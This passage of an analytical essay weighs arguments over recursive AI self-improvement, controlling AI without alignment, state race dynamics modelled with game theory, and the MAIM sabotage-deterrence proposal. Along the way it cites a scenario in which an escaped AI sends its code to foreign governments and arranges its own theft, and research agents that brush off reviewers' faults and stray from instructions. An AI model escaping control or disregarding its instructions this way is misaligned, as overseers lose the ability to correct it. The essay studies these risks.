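The wicked-problem claim explains why no single breakthrough would end the danger, but it doesn't show that control would fail. People manage many such problems, such as running a central bank or keeping an army loyal, without ever solving them. They rely on having time to carry out audits and inquiries and to replace whoever made the mistake. At a tenfold speed-up, an annual audit would cover ten years' worth of change.

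### Could AIs do the safety work as well?

The most direct reply is that whatever speeds up AI research also speeds up research on keeping AI safe. Anthropic has some evidence for this from an experiment published in April 2026, in which agents running on Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each generation of AI that designs its successor would face more or less the same problem. Scores were expected to fall between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of that gap in a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing power.

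The result is impressive and the problem matters, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The scoring rules are the larger difficulty. Agents can try hundreds of ideas when they can use a score to see which one worked. No such score exists for whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has thought of, and agents that work fast would go wrong faster if they relied on a bad proxy for it.

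Hendrycks and colleagues say that AIs will have to do research on safeguards, because people couldn't upgrade the safeguards quickly enough. They worry about how much of this research would get done, since safety tests use chips that could otherwise make the AI more capable. Developers might keep the present balance between safety and capabilities research while both went ten times faster, but that balance has produced safeguards that Hendrycks and colleagues rate as only moderately dependable.

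A more ambitious version of the reply is that if the first generation is honest and better than people at finding faults in AI, it should build a second generation that is at least as honest, which can then do the same for a third. People would not need to understand the twentieth generation if they had good reason to trust the first. This is the hopeful row of the table, where the risk halves with each generation, and it depends almost entirely on I. J. Good's condition that the first machine be docile.

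Even some of the most worried forecasters accept part of this. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a late 2025 essay by three forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion and two computer scientists who don't. The forecasters (Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had written the scenario *AI 2027*) thought it might one day make sense to give AIs important responsibilities, once someone had rigorously shown them to be aligned or adequately controlled. They said nobody was close to that level of assurance. All five agreed that alignment was unsolved and that models would continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss. If so, people could start with a generation that only seems trustworthy, and every later generation would inherit the problem from a more capable predecessor.

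### Could progress be slow enough to correct?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most developed opposing case. They treat AI as a powerful general technology comparable to electricity. In a September 2025 guide to their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people put it to use, which gives institutions many opportunities to intervene. They don't expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove the many limits on AI that lie outside the system.

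Self-driving cars are one of their examples. Engineers repeatedly drove the cars, collected data and made improvements. This took more than two decades because each round had to be safe before the next could be larger. Much useful knowledge about people and economies also comes from experiments that societies won't allow anyone to run quickly.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades reflect how inefficiently present AI learns from data. It adds that AI companies don't have to wait for the rest of society, because they face little regulation, are good at using AI, and already use their newest models in their own research. I find the second answer stronger, because AI research takes place largely on computers that the companies already own.

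Inefficiencies inside the laboratory could still slow progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the possibility that research labour would grow faster than anyone's ability to coordinate it, so that a million AI researchers would get much less done than one would expect from their number. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, a newsletter essay, goes further and predicts roughly linear progress, because adding agents to a problem also adds waste and repetition. Slower progress would give people more time but would not make the work easier to check, and reviewers might have to search through a lot of duplicated research to find the part that mattered.

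There is also evidence that AIs still lacked some of the judgement research requires. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers outright, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had done the work, and developers have since released stronger models.

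If such weaknesses meant that people still had to do even a fifth of the work, the total speed-up could not exceed fivefold. But the way the agents failed also weakens the hope that AIs will correct themselves. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on. They also strayed from explicit instructions about time and length. If agents like these designed their own successors, they would make slow progress, and they could also be slow to abandon a safety method that their own reviewers had told them was failing.

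Hendrycks and Khoja themselves note that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, and they argue that rival states could intervene in that time. The developer's own staff would also have a chance to notice a fault and stop the recursion.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument, which doesn't depend on slow progress, is that people can control AI without first giving it the right values. They think that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Developers and users would audit systems before and during use, monitor them, let people step in when something looks wrong, and give each system only the access its task requires. Ordinary computer security works in much the same way, without relying on programs to have good values.

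Narayanan and Kapoor's claim relies heavily on the premise that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues are describing a recursion that might produce superintelligence. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about controlling AI of roughly human ability, that doesn't tell us what would happen with more capable AI. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

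The AI Futures Project agrees that controls of this kind are useful while AI is close to human level. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps keep humanity alive long enough to find something better. But it expects such controls to fail later, and compares the situation to that of an intelligence agency with excellent computer security, which still has to worry about whether its employees are working for the other side.

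The two camps are closer on policy than this suggests. In the joint essay they agreed that people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned, that current AIs should not have autonomous control of data centres or technology companies, and that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic. Handing AI research over to today's AIs would come close to giving them autonomous control of data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be able to keep these limits in place, and they do not defend letting AIs start designing their own successors.

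Narayanan and Kapoor also object to probabilities like the one implied by "highly likely". In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes, they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents from past records, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but there is no record of AI catastrophes and no precise model of them. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a real risk, and that in early March 2020 predicting a worldwide pandemic still required unproven assumptions. The objection counts against "highly likely and the default", because nobody has produced a calculation to support it. It has much less force against "heightened risk", because uncertainty about whether a danger exists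 is a poor reason to ignore it.

### When each side would be right

Hendrycks and colleagues would be right about a full-speed recursion if checking a new generation of AI took people nearly as long as building it would have. Any large speed-up would then leave most of the work unchecked. Their case would be stronger still if capable models failed in ways that weaker ones never had, because small-scale tests would then give false comfort. It would also be stronger if AIs could spread or entrench themselves before anyone noticed the fault.

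Critics of the argument would be right if people could easily check the results of safety work, so that AIs could speed it up without misleading anyone, and if each generation of AI made its successor easier to correct. They would also be right if chip shortages or the need for real-world trials slowed each round of development and the people in charge used the delay to look for faults.

Slowing development would not be enough by itself to keep humans in control. If people have a 5 per cent chance of losing control with each generation and never catch a failure, their chance of keeping control through twenty generations is 36 per cent, whether those generations take one year or forty.

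## Why a state might start a recursion it could not control

A government might start a recursion it knew was dangerous if it thought a rival could get there first. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in this position would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. They cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", whose users thought defeat by an adversary was worse than the risk of nuclear war.

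### What a state could hope to win

The largest prize is a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish it from a lesser advantage, with which a state could, for example, wreck a rival's power grid at will but would still have to fear its nuclear missiles. A monopoly would remove that fear. New sensors might reveal the position of every submarine, or a missile defence might stop any missiles that survived a first strike. A state with a superintelligence wouldn't have to guess in advance which weapon would matter, because the AI would speed up all military research.

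A state probably needs a long lead to dominate a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every intellectual task. Much of this literature discusses a race to AGI, on the view that superintelligence could soon follow.) A state with level 30 AI might overpower one at level 15 yet have little advantage over one at level 29. A recursion is the most obvious way to open such a gap, but it would have to run fast, leaving people less time to notice and correct faults.

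*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) bases much of its case against racing on this overlap. A state that races because it believes AI could defeat every army should also expect the race to be more dangerous, since an AI that powerful would be the worst thing to lose control of.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes conflicting views on how much a state could gain by winning the race. James Fearon doubts that any AI could make a first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power reliable, because the defender can build decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect vital systems from networks, and the attacker can't rehearse. If Fearon is right, a strategic monopoly may be out of reach. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, and President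 Trump's stated belief is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

### Compton's three in a million

Hendrycks and colleagues contrast the risk they expect leaders to take with a much stricter limit from the Manhattan Project. Some of the project's scientists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues report that Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk of this would be acceptable, and that Compton answered three in a million. They would like governments to stay close to that limit with AI.

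The evidence for the figure is poor. The figure comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, fourteen years after the first test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Buck's account that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster exceeded about three in a million, but calculations put it slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, replied that there was never any such probability. Ignition was "simply impossible" because the heated air would lose energy as radiation faster than nuclear reactions could supply it.

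In a 1991 interview transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015), Bethe also said that Compton never saw the calculations. Horgan's note mistakenly gives the odds as one in three million, which makes Compton's limit nine times stricter than it was. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* raises doubts about how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

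Hendrycks and colleagues also seem to have the date wrong. They place the conversation after Germany's defeat, but Bethe remembered the scare as happening in 1942, and Nautilus dates Compton's meeting with Oppenheimer to July 1943. Either date makes the story a better example for their purpose, because the Americans still feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Compton reportedly said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

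The physicists could answer their question with calculations before anyone built a bomb, but no one can calculate whether the risk of a recursion is three in a million or 30 per cent. A government that adopted Compton's limit today would therefore in effect be banning recursions.

### A small model of the choice

Suppose that a government values a controlled victory at 1, a rival's controlled victory at 0, the status quo at 0.5 and a loss of control at −4. These values are invented. If p is the chance of losing control, then

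value of starting = 1 × (1 − p) − 4 × p = 1 − 5p

If the alternative is the status quo, starting the recursion looks better when 1 − 5p is more than 0.5, so the risk p must be below 10 per cent. If the alternative is a rival's safe victory, the limit rises to 20 per cent. The limit doubles only because the government's expectation about its rival has changed, since the technology is equally dangerous in both cases.

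The two limits depend heavily on the value of −4 given to losing control. If that value is −L instead, the limits are 0.5/(1 + L) and 1/(1 + L).

| Value of losing control | Highest risk worth taking, against the status quo | Highest risk worth taking, against a rival's safe victory |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no worse than defeat | 50% | Any risk |
| −4 | 10% | 20% |
| −99 | 0.5% | 1% |
| −333,000 | 1.5 in a million | 3 in a million |

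According to Buck, Compton was comparing the end of the world with a Nazi victory, so his limit belongs in the last column. A government would adopt that limit only if it thought losing control was worse than defeat by hundreds of thousands of times the difference between victory and defeat.

Katzke and Futerman give an example that fits the top row. The United States expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If American leaders care only about national survival and consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will build it. But if China were certain to keep control of its AI, leaders who thought extinction more than twice as bad as domination would hold back, unless they also gave some weight to the benefits of winning.

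Now suppose the rival is about to start and would run the same risk. Letting it go ahead is worth −4p, since the best outcome is defeat and the worst is a disaster for everyone. Starting in its place is worth 1 − 5p, which is higher unless disaster is certain. At a risk of 50 per cent, starting in the rival's place is worth −1.5 and letting it go ahead is worth −2. Each government can make this calculation about the other, although both would much prefer the status quo, which is worth 0.5.

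This conclusion holds only if one project replaces the other. A government that can't stop its rival may only be adding a second project. Suppose both projects run to the end, either could ruin everyone, and each has an even chance of winning if neither causes ruin. Joining is then worth 4.5(1 − p)² − 4 and staying out is worth 4(1 − p) − 4, so joining looks better only if p, the risk from each project, is below about 11 per cent. A government that says it has no choice but to race should therefore be able to explain how its own project would stop the rival's.

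The model leaves out a good deal:

- Leaders don't know p. If several governments estimate the same risk, the one with the lowest estimate will probably start first, and its estimate is likely to be too low.
- A race raises p, because developers skip tests to save time, while a delay might lower it by giving safety researchers longer to work.
- AI that falls short of superintelligence still brings in money and military strength along the way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include such interim returns in their model.
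- A leader who faces an election next year may care more about looking weak than about a disaster ten years off.
- Rivals may respond by sabotaging the project or by offering an agreement.

### How separate risks add up

If two independent projects each have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. With five projects it is 41 per cent. Each government could be well within the 20 per cent limit that applies when it fears a rival's safe victory, but together the five would impose a risk of about twice that limit on everyone, including countries with no project.

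As with successive generations of AI, the total risk would be lower if the projects shared the same safeguards, and could stay close to 10 per cent. The first project to succeed might also shut the others down. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a state that safely builds the first AGI could still lose control of a later, stronger system.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which competitors choose how much risk to take. Teams differ in ability, and each decides how many precautions to keep. Precautions slow a team down, and the fastest team wins. The fewer precautions the winner kept, the more likely it is to cause a disaster instead of succeeding. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving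 from the bottom of the range of ability to the top.

| How teams view a rival's success | Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everybody knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as a disaster | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| As bad as a disaster | 5 | 80% | 83% |
| Half as bad | 2 | 0% | 42% |
| Half as bad | 5 | 60% | 67% |

These percentages depend far too much on the set-up to serve as forecasts, but the pattern is useful. Less hostility between teams reduces the risk a great deal, while having more teams increases it. Surprisingly, knowing about rivals' progress also increases the risk, because a team that can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

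Later writers have disagreed about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They cut the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a lasting monopoly is doubtful. They then say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the strict sense, because a state with these payoffs would still never do worse by racing than by holding back. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 either way. If its rival races, it gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back.

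The better argument for holding back is that a state that races gives its rival a reason to race too, while a state that holds back can still use threats or agreements to restrain its rival.

Katzke and Futerman see the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it believes the other will, and to race if it believes the other is racing. The practical problem is then how each state can show the other that it is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, such evidence would be useless or harmful, because a state that knew its rival was holding back would race and win.

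Which of these games applies depends on how bad leaders think a loss of control would be, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate the boundaries. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Take two evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and expect the winner to take everything. If a safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 0, their formulas give these results:

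- If catastrophe is worth more than about −1.6, both states race.
- If it is worth between about −1.6 and −8.9, they face a trust dilemma.
- If it is worth less than about −8.9, each holds back even if the other races.

The −4 in the small model is well within the range for a trust dilemma. The results change when one state is clearly ahead, because the leader may then prefer to pause while the state behind uses the chance to catch up. Root (2026) also finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative risks to a race model can create conditions for cooperation.

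States have an incentive to race, but only under some conditions. Roussel and colleagues think that leaders have become more worried about losing control, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. These are weak evidence of what a president would do if told that a rival was six months from superintelligence.

### The case for racing

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing to build superintelligence. He wrote that it would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". An authoritarian state that won the race might abolish free elections everywhere and make its rule permanent. People who hold this view can accept every warning about control and still conclude that a careful democracy should build superintelligence before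 a dictatorship that would take less care.

Hunter Ash gave a bleaker version of this argument in 2026, which *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disputes. Ash argues that "there is no pause button", that nobody could enforce a treaty, and that the loser of this race couldn't retaliate as it could in a nuclear war.

Supporters of racing can also argue that slowing AI down would slow safety research, because safety researchers need strong models to study and may need the models' help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reconstruct this argument before attacking it, reply that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with the models at each level before stronger ones replace them.

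Another common argument is that a state with a comfortable lead can use some of it to be cautious. A state a year ahead, for example, can stop for six months of tests and still win. This works only if the lead is large and the government is willing to use it that way. Katzke and Futerman argue that a large lead is also what would most tempt a rival to attack.

In the 2025 volume, Sarah Kreps argues instead for a faster and more open race. She most fears a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is to AGI and governments misjudge one another, and she thinks such a race would shorten it. Miles Brundage answers that speed is itself the danger, because competitors are already cutting corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model also counts against Kreps's proposal, since openness about ability makes the teams in the model less careful. But their model deals with accidents,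 whereas Kreps is mainly concerned with war, and openness could easily reduce one risk while increasing the other.

The case for racing is strongest if the rival will certainly race and would take less care. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race in that situation, because they think it unrealistic. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race could create the competitor that its supporters fear, but if they are wrong, a side that holds back alone could be badly harmed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States hedge by no longer trying to win or slow the race and concentrating on being able to withstand the outcome.

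### When a company, a faction or a thief gets the result

Even a recursion that produced an obedient AI might not give the government a victory it controlled, because the AI could be obeying someone else. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over the rest of the country that the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup far easier.

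People who attempt a coup today need the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. With a large enough workforce of obedient AIs, they would need far fewer people. Katzke and Futerman therefore want AI that puts constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. This is compatible with human control, since an AI could decline to help with a coup and still accept shutdown and retraining. However, a faction in charge of training could remove the refusals. To prevent this, a government would need several institutions to approve each change, but Katzke and Futerman expect a race to push development towards speed and secrecy.

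A government could lose exclusive control through theft even if everyone inside the project were loyal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means a company can keep out the best-resourced states. The experts thought a company would find it very hard to reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without breaking in, by training its own model on the answers the first model gives to ordinary customers.

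Both dangers make starting less attractive. In the small model, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a faction takes the AI, and that the government considers this as bad as defeat. The highest risk of losing control that is worth taking to change the status quo then falls from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent. If there is instead an even chance that a thief restores the balance of power, making victory worth no more than the status quo, the limit falls to about 5 per cent. It falls to zero if theft is certain.

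A thief who kept developing the stolen model would create another project that could lose control of its AI, perhaps with fewer safeguards. An escaped AI might also arrange its own theft. Rendall and colleagues quote a scenario by the researcher Lukas Gloor in which an AI sends its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world.

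Tighter security would help, but Katzke and Futerman think it has drawbacks. Constant surveillance might drive away the best researchers, and gathering everything in one guarded place would make the project easier to destroy. If spies get in, the rival keeps pace and there is no monopoly, but keeping them out may lead the rival to attack before the project is finished.

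## The 2025 dispute over deterring a recursion by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states already have the motive and the means to sabotage one another's most threatening AI projects. In March 2025 they proposed that governments use this threat to deter such projects by making clear which ones they would attack. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and their clearest example of a project worth attacking is a recursion.

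The idea of using force against AI projects predates MAIM. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in *Time* that countries should agree on a moratorium on frontier AI and be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as David Abecassis recalls in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Yudkowsky wanted force to uphold an existing agreement, whereas under MAIM the threats come first, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to push states towards agreements.

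### How the threat would work

Suppose the Chinese government learns that an American project is about to start a recursion. According to the MAIM account, the government would reason roughly as follows.

1. If the Americans lose control of their AI, the disaster may reach China.
2. If they keep control, they may gain weapons against which China has no defence.
3. China can't rely on American promises not to use those weapons.
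4. Either way China's survival is at risk, so it should disable the project before it succeeds.
5. American leaders can foresee this, which gives them a reason not to start.

Washington could reason the same way about a Chinese project. Officials on either side don't have to decide whether the rival's AI would obey its makers, because either outcome would be bad for them.

If the project went ahead anyway, the threatened state would respond with increasingly severe measures. It would start with espionage, then covertly sabotage training to spoil or slow it. Next would come open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis sees starting with milder measures as useful because it gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

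Hendrycks and Khoja believe developers can't protect their projects against sabotage in the near term. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down in the race.

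Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to make the arrangement more stable:

- Governments explain in advance how they would escalate, and tie each step to a concrete security interest.
- Developers build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- Rivals keep discussing which activities they consider unacceptable, and revise the list as AI changes.
- States avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that others would see as a drastic escalation.
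- Rivals get enough access, eventually through inspections, to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs a consumer chatbot.

Under the fourth measure, states would leave some of their most valuable property exposed to rivals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security would have to be strong enough to keep advanced AI from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage it. It is hard to see how a company could deliberately design security that does both, though many companies may have neglected theirs enough that rival governments could already get in.

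### Pre-emption instead of retaliation

The name MAIM recalls MAD, the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, in which fear of retaliation prevents a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, however, a state that feels threatened strikes first, before its rival has finished building its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also ask less of MAIM than of MAD, because it has to hold only for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

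*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula that helps to explain what retaliation contributed. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of acting. A first strike is then worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With invented values of 1 for I and 100 for D, a state that is 90 per cent sure of destroying the arsenal would strike if the prize exceeded about 12. If it is only 10 per cent sure, the prize must exceed 910. A state with a secure arsenal can therefore wait fairly safely. The paper assumes that the loser of an AI race could not hit back, so waiting would not offer the same safety. MAIM in effect tries to supply the missing deterrent through sabotage, which would have to happen before the winner had nothing left to fear.

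In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War. He argues that peace then depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM needs both sides to stay ready to launch one.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compare MAIM with MAD in more detail in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They credit MAD's success to seven conditions, including an unmistakable trigger, clear knowledge of who attacked, and retaliation that almost certainly succeeds. They find each condition missing or doubtful for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this comparison judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. They argue that a saboteur doesn't need an arsenal that survives a first strike, and that the risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if the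 developer would never find out who was responsible.

That answer works for a single covert attack but fits less well with the ladder, where early attacks also signal that a state has crossed a line. An anonymous attack signals this poorly, since the victim may not know whom to negotiate with or may mistake the damage for an ordinary fault. If the attacker identifies itself, the victim can retaliate, and several of the conditions on Wildeford and Delaney's list matter again.

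### The difficulty of seeing a recursion from outside

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can't watch one another's AI work closely enough for deterrence to work. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it was racing ahead, and trigger a needless attack. Or they might overlook a new design for AI models and do nothing until China had won. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both this critique and the reply.

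Satellites and trade records can reveal chips and data centres, but better algorithms leave few such traces. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built for much less than American companies were spending. Arnold adds that spies would have to cover many laboratories at once, and that each side would try to mislead the other about its progress. Intelligence about a rival's progress can also help the spying state catch up, so the rival has reason to treat monitoring as theft.

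A recursion is an especially difficult case. AI research can use the same chips, building and power whether or not humans direct it, so a foreign government would need internal records or a source on the staff to tell the difference. The change could also be gradual. Abecassis compares it to "salami slicing", in which a state takes steps so small that none seems to justify a response. A company might let AIs choose one more kind of experiment each month, and its rivals would struggle to say when the recursion began.

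Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely whether or not anybody adopts MAIM. Without MAIM, states would still fear one another's projects and might attack on bad information, while MAIM at least gives them a reason to permit more transparency. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive an attack would have to be.

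They are right that MAIM didn't create the observation problem. But a government that relied on MAIM would still have to identify the right target, and the reply mostly offers future improvements for doing so. Abecassis had already pointed out that the plan is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. This is less of a problem for a state whose espionage is already good enough, as China's may be. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that American projects probably lack the security to stop China from following their technical progress. It also notes that doubts about whether language models will lead to superintelligence are more common among influential people in China than in the United States. Chinese intelligence could therefore have an accurate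 picture of an American recursion and still fail to alarm its own leaders.

Arnold thinks the United States would probably find it much harder to infiltrate Chinese laboratories than China would to infiltrate American ones. But many Chinese companies publish their models openly, which reveals part of what a spy would want to know.

### Whether threats would deter a project or start a war

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, writing for RAND in 2025, argued that MAIM might fail to stop anybody and might also cause a war. They wrote that a state would lose about as much by stopping AI development voluntarily as by suffering a successful attack, since either would end its programme, so it might as well continue and risk the attack.

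The model of a government's choice in the previous section shows how strong this point is. It valued a controlled victory at 1, the status quo at 0.5 and a loss of control at −4. If the risk of losing control is 5 per cent, starting a recursion is worth 0.75. If a rival may sabotage the recursion, which would restore the status quo and also leave the government worse off by k through wasted money or further punishment, starting is still better when the chance of sabotage is below 0.25/(0.25 + k).

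| Extra cost of being sabotaged (k) | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0 | Even certain sabotage leaves the government indifferent |
| 0.1 | 71% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 | 20% |

If a state that races risks losing only its programme, the RAND argument is correct that this threat doesn't deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja in effect answer that the state would lose more than that, so k isn't zero. It would have to spend heavily on fortifying its project, and would face further escalation once its hostile intentions were plain. They add that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, because threats aimed at the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, would push the rival towards safer ones. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes deterrence rely much more on punishment and less on sabotage. Abecassis warns that punishment is the more dangerous kind of deterrence, since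 it can mean attacks on things other than AI.

Sabotage may delay an AI project without ending it. Developers can restore a damaged model from the last good copy, and Abecassis reports that Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI covertly, and both carried on more slowly. Delay could still help if developers used the time for safety work. But if sabotage subtly corrupted a model and nobody noticed, that model might design its successors, and the attack would have increased the danger it was meant to reduce.

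Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could physically attack hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If only a few sites have enough chips for a recursion, the attacker would need to hit far fewer targets, but it would still be bombing a nuclear power. The RAND authors feared that constant suspicion would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side might attack because it misread the other. A state that expected an attack would also have a reason to build superintelligence faster, because superintelligence might let it block the attack.

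Hendrycks and Khoja reject the charge that threats of sabotage are coercive. In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and the state that disrupts it is defending itself. They expect international norms to shift toward this view as officials grasp what superintelligence would mean. Even if they are right, the sabotaged state may disagree, and that disagreement could start a war.

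Wildeford and Delaney make a related point that the reply doesn't overcome. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China would have to consider that risk before sabotaging an American data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of American threat as evidence that vague deterrents work, noting that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. If a vague nuclear threat protects the grid, it could protect a recursion too.

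### How large a lead a recursion could give

MAIM assumes that the winner could dominate everyone else. Wildeford and Delaney doubted this in April 2025, estimating that China was only about six months behind the United States. They thought China could probably steal a leading model if it wanted to, and that nuclear powers could harden their arsenals enough to keep a credible deterrent. If the winner would not gain a decisive lead, a rival would have little reason to risk war by sabotaging it.

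Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion could open a gap that ordinary progress doesn't. Arithmetic partly supports this. At today's pace, a six-month lead is worth six months of progress. If both countries ran recursions at ten times that pace, the same six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at today's pace.

A reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that stealing a model's weights counts as maiming, because it narrows the gap between states. Theft would be a less violent way to prevent domination than bombing a data centre, but it would do nothing about loss of control.

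The reply on this point is also in tension with the reply on time. To explain how a recursion could defeat a close rival, Hendrycks and Khoja say that an overwhelming advantage, or a devastating loss of control, might come "only shortly after" AI research reaches machine speed. They quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, imagining a decade of research in a year or even a month. But to explain how rivals could intervene, they need the recursion to be slow. Both can be true only if the recursion is fast enough to produce a dangerous lead and slow enough for someone to interrupt it.

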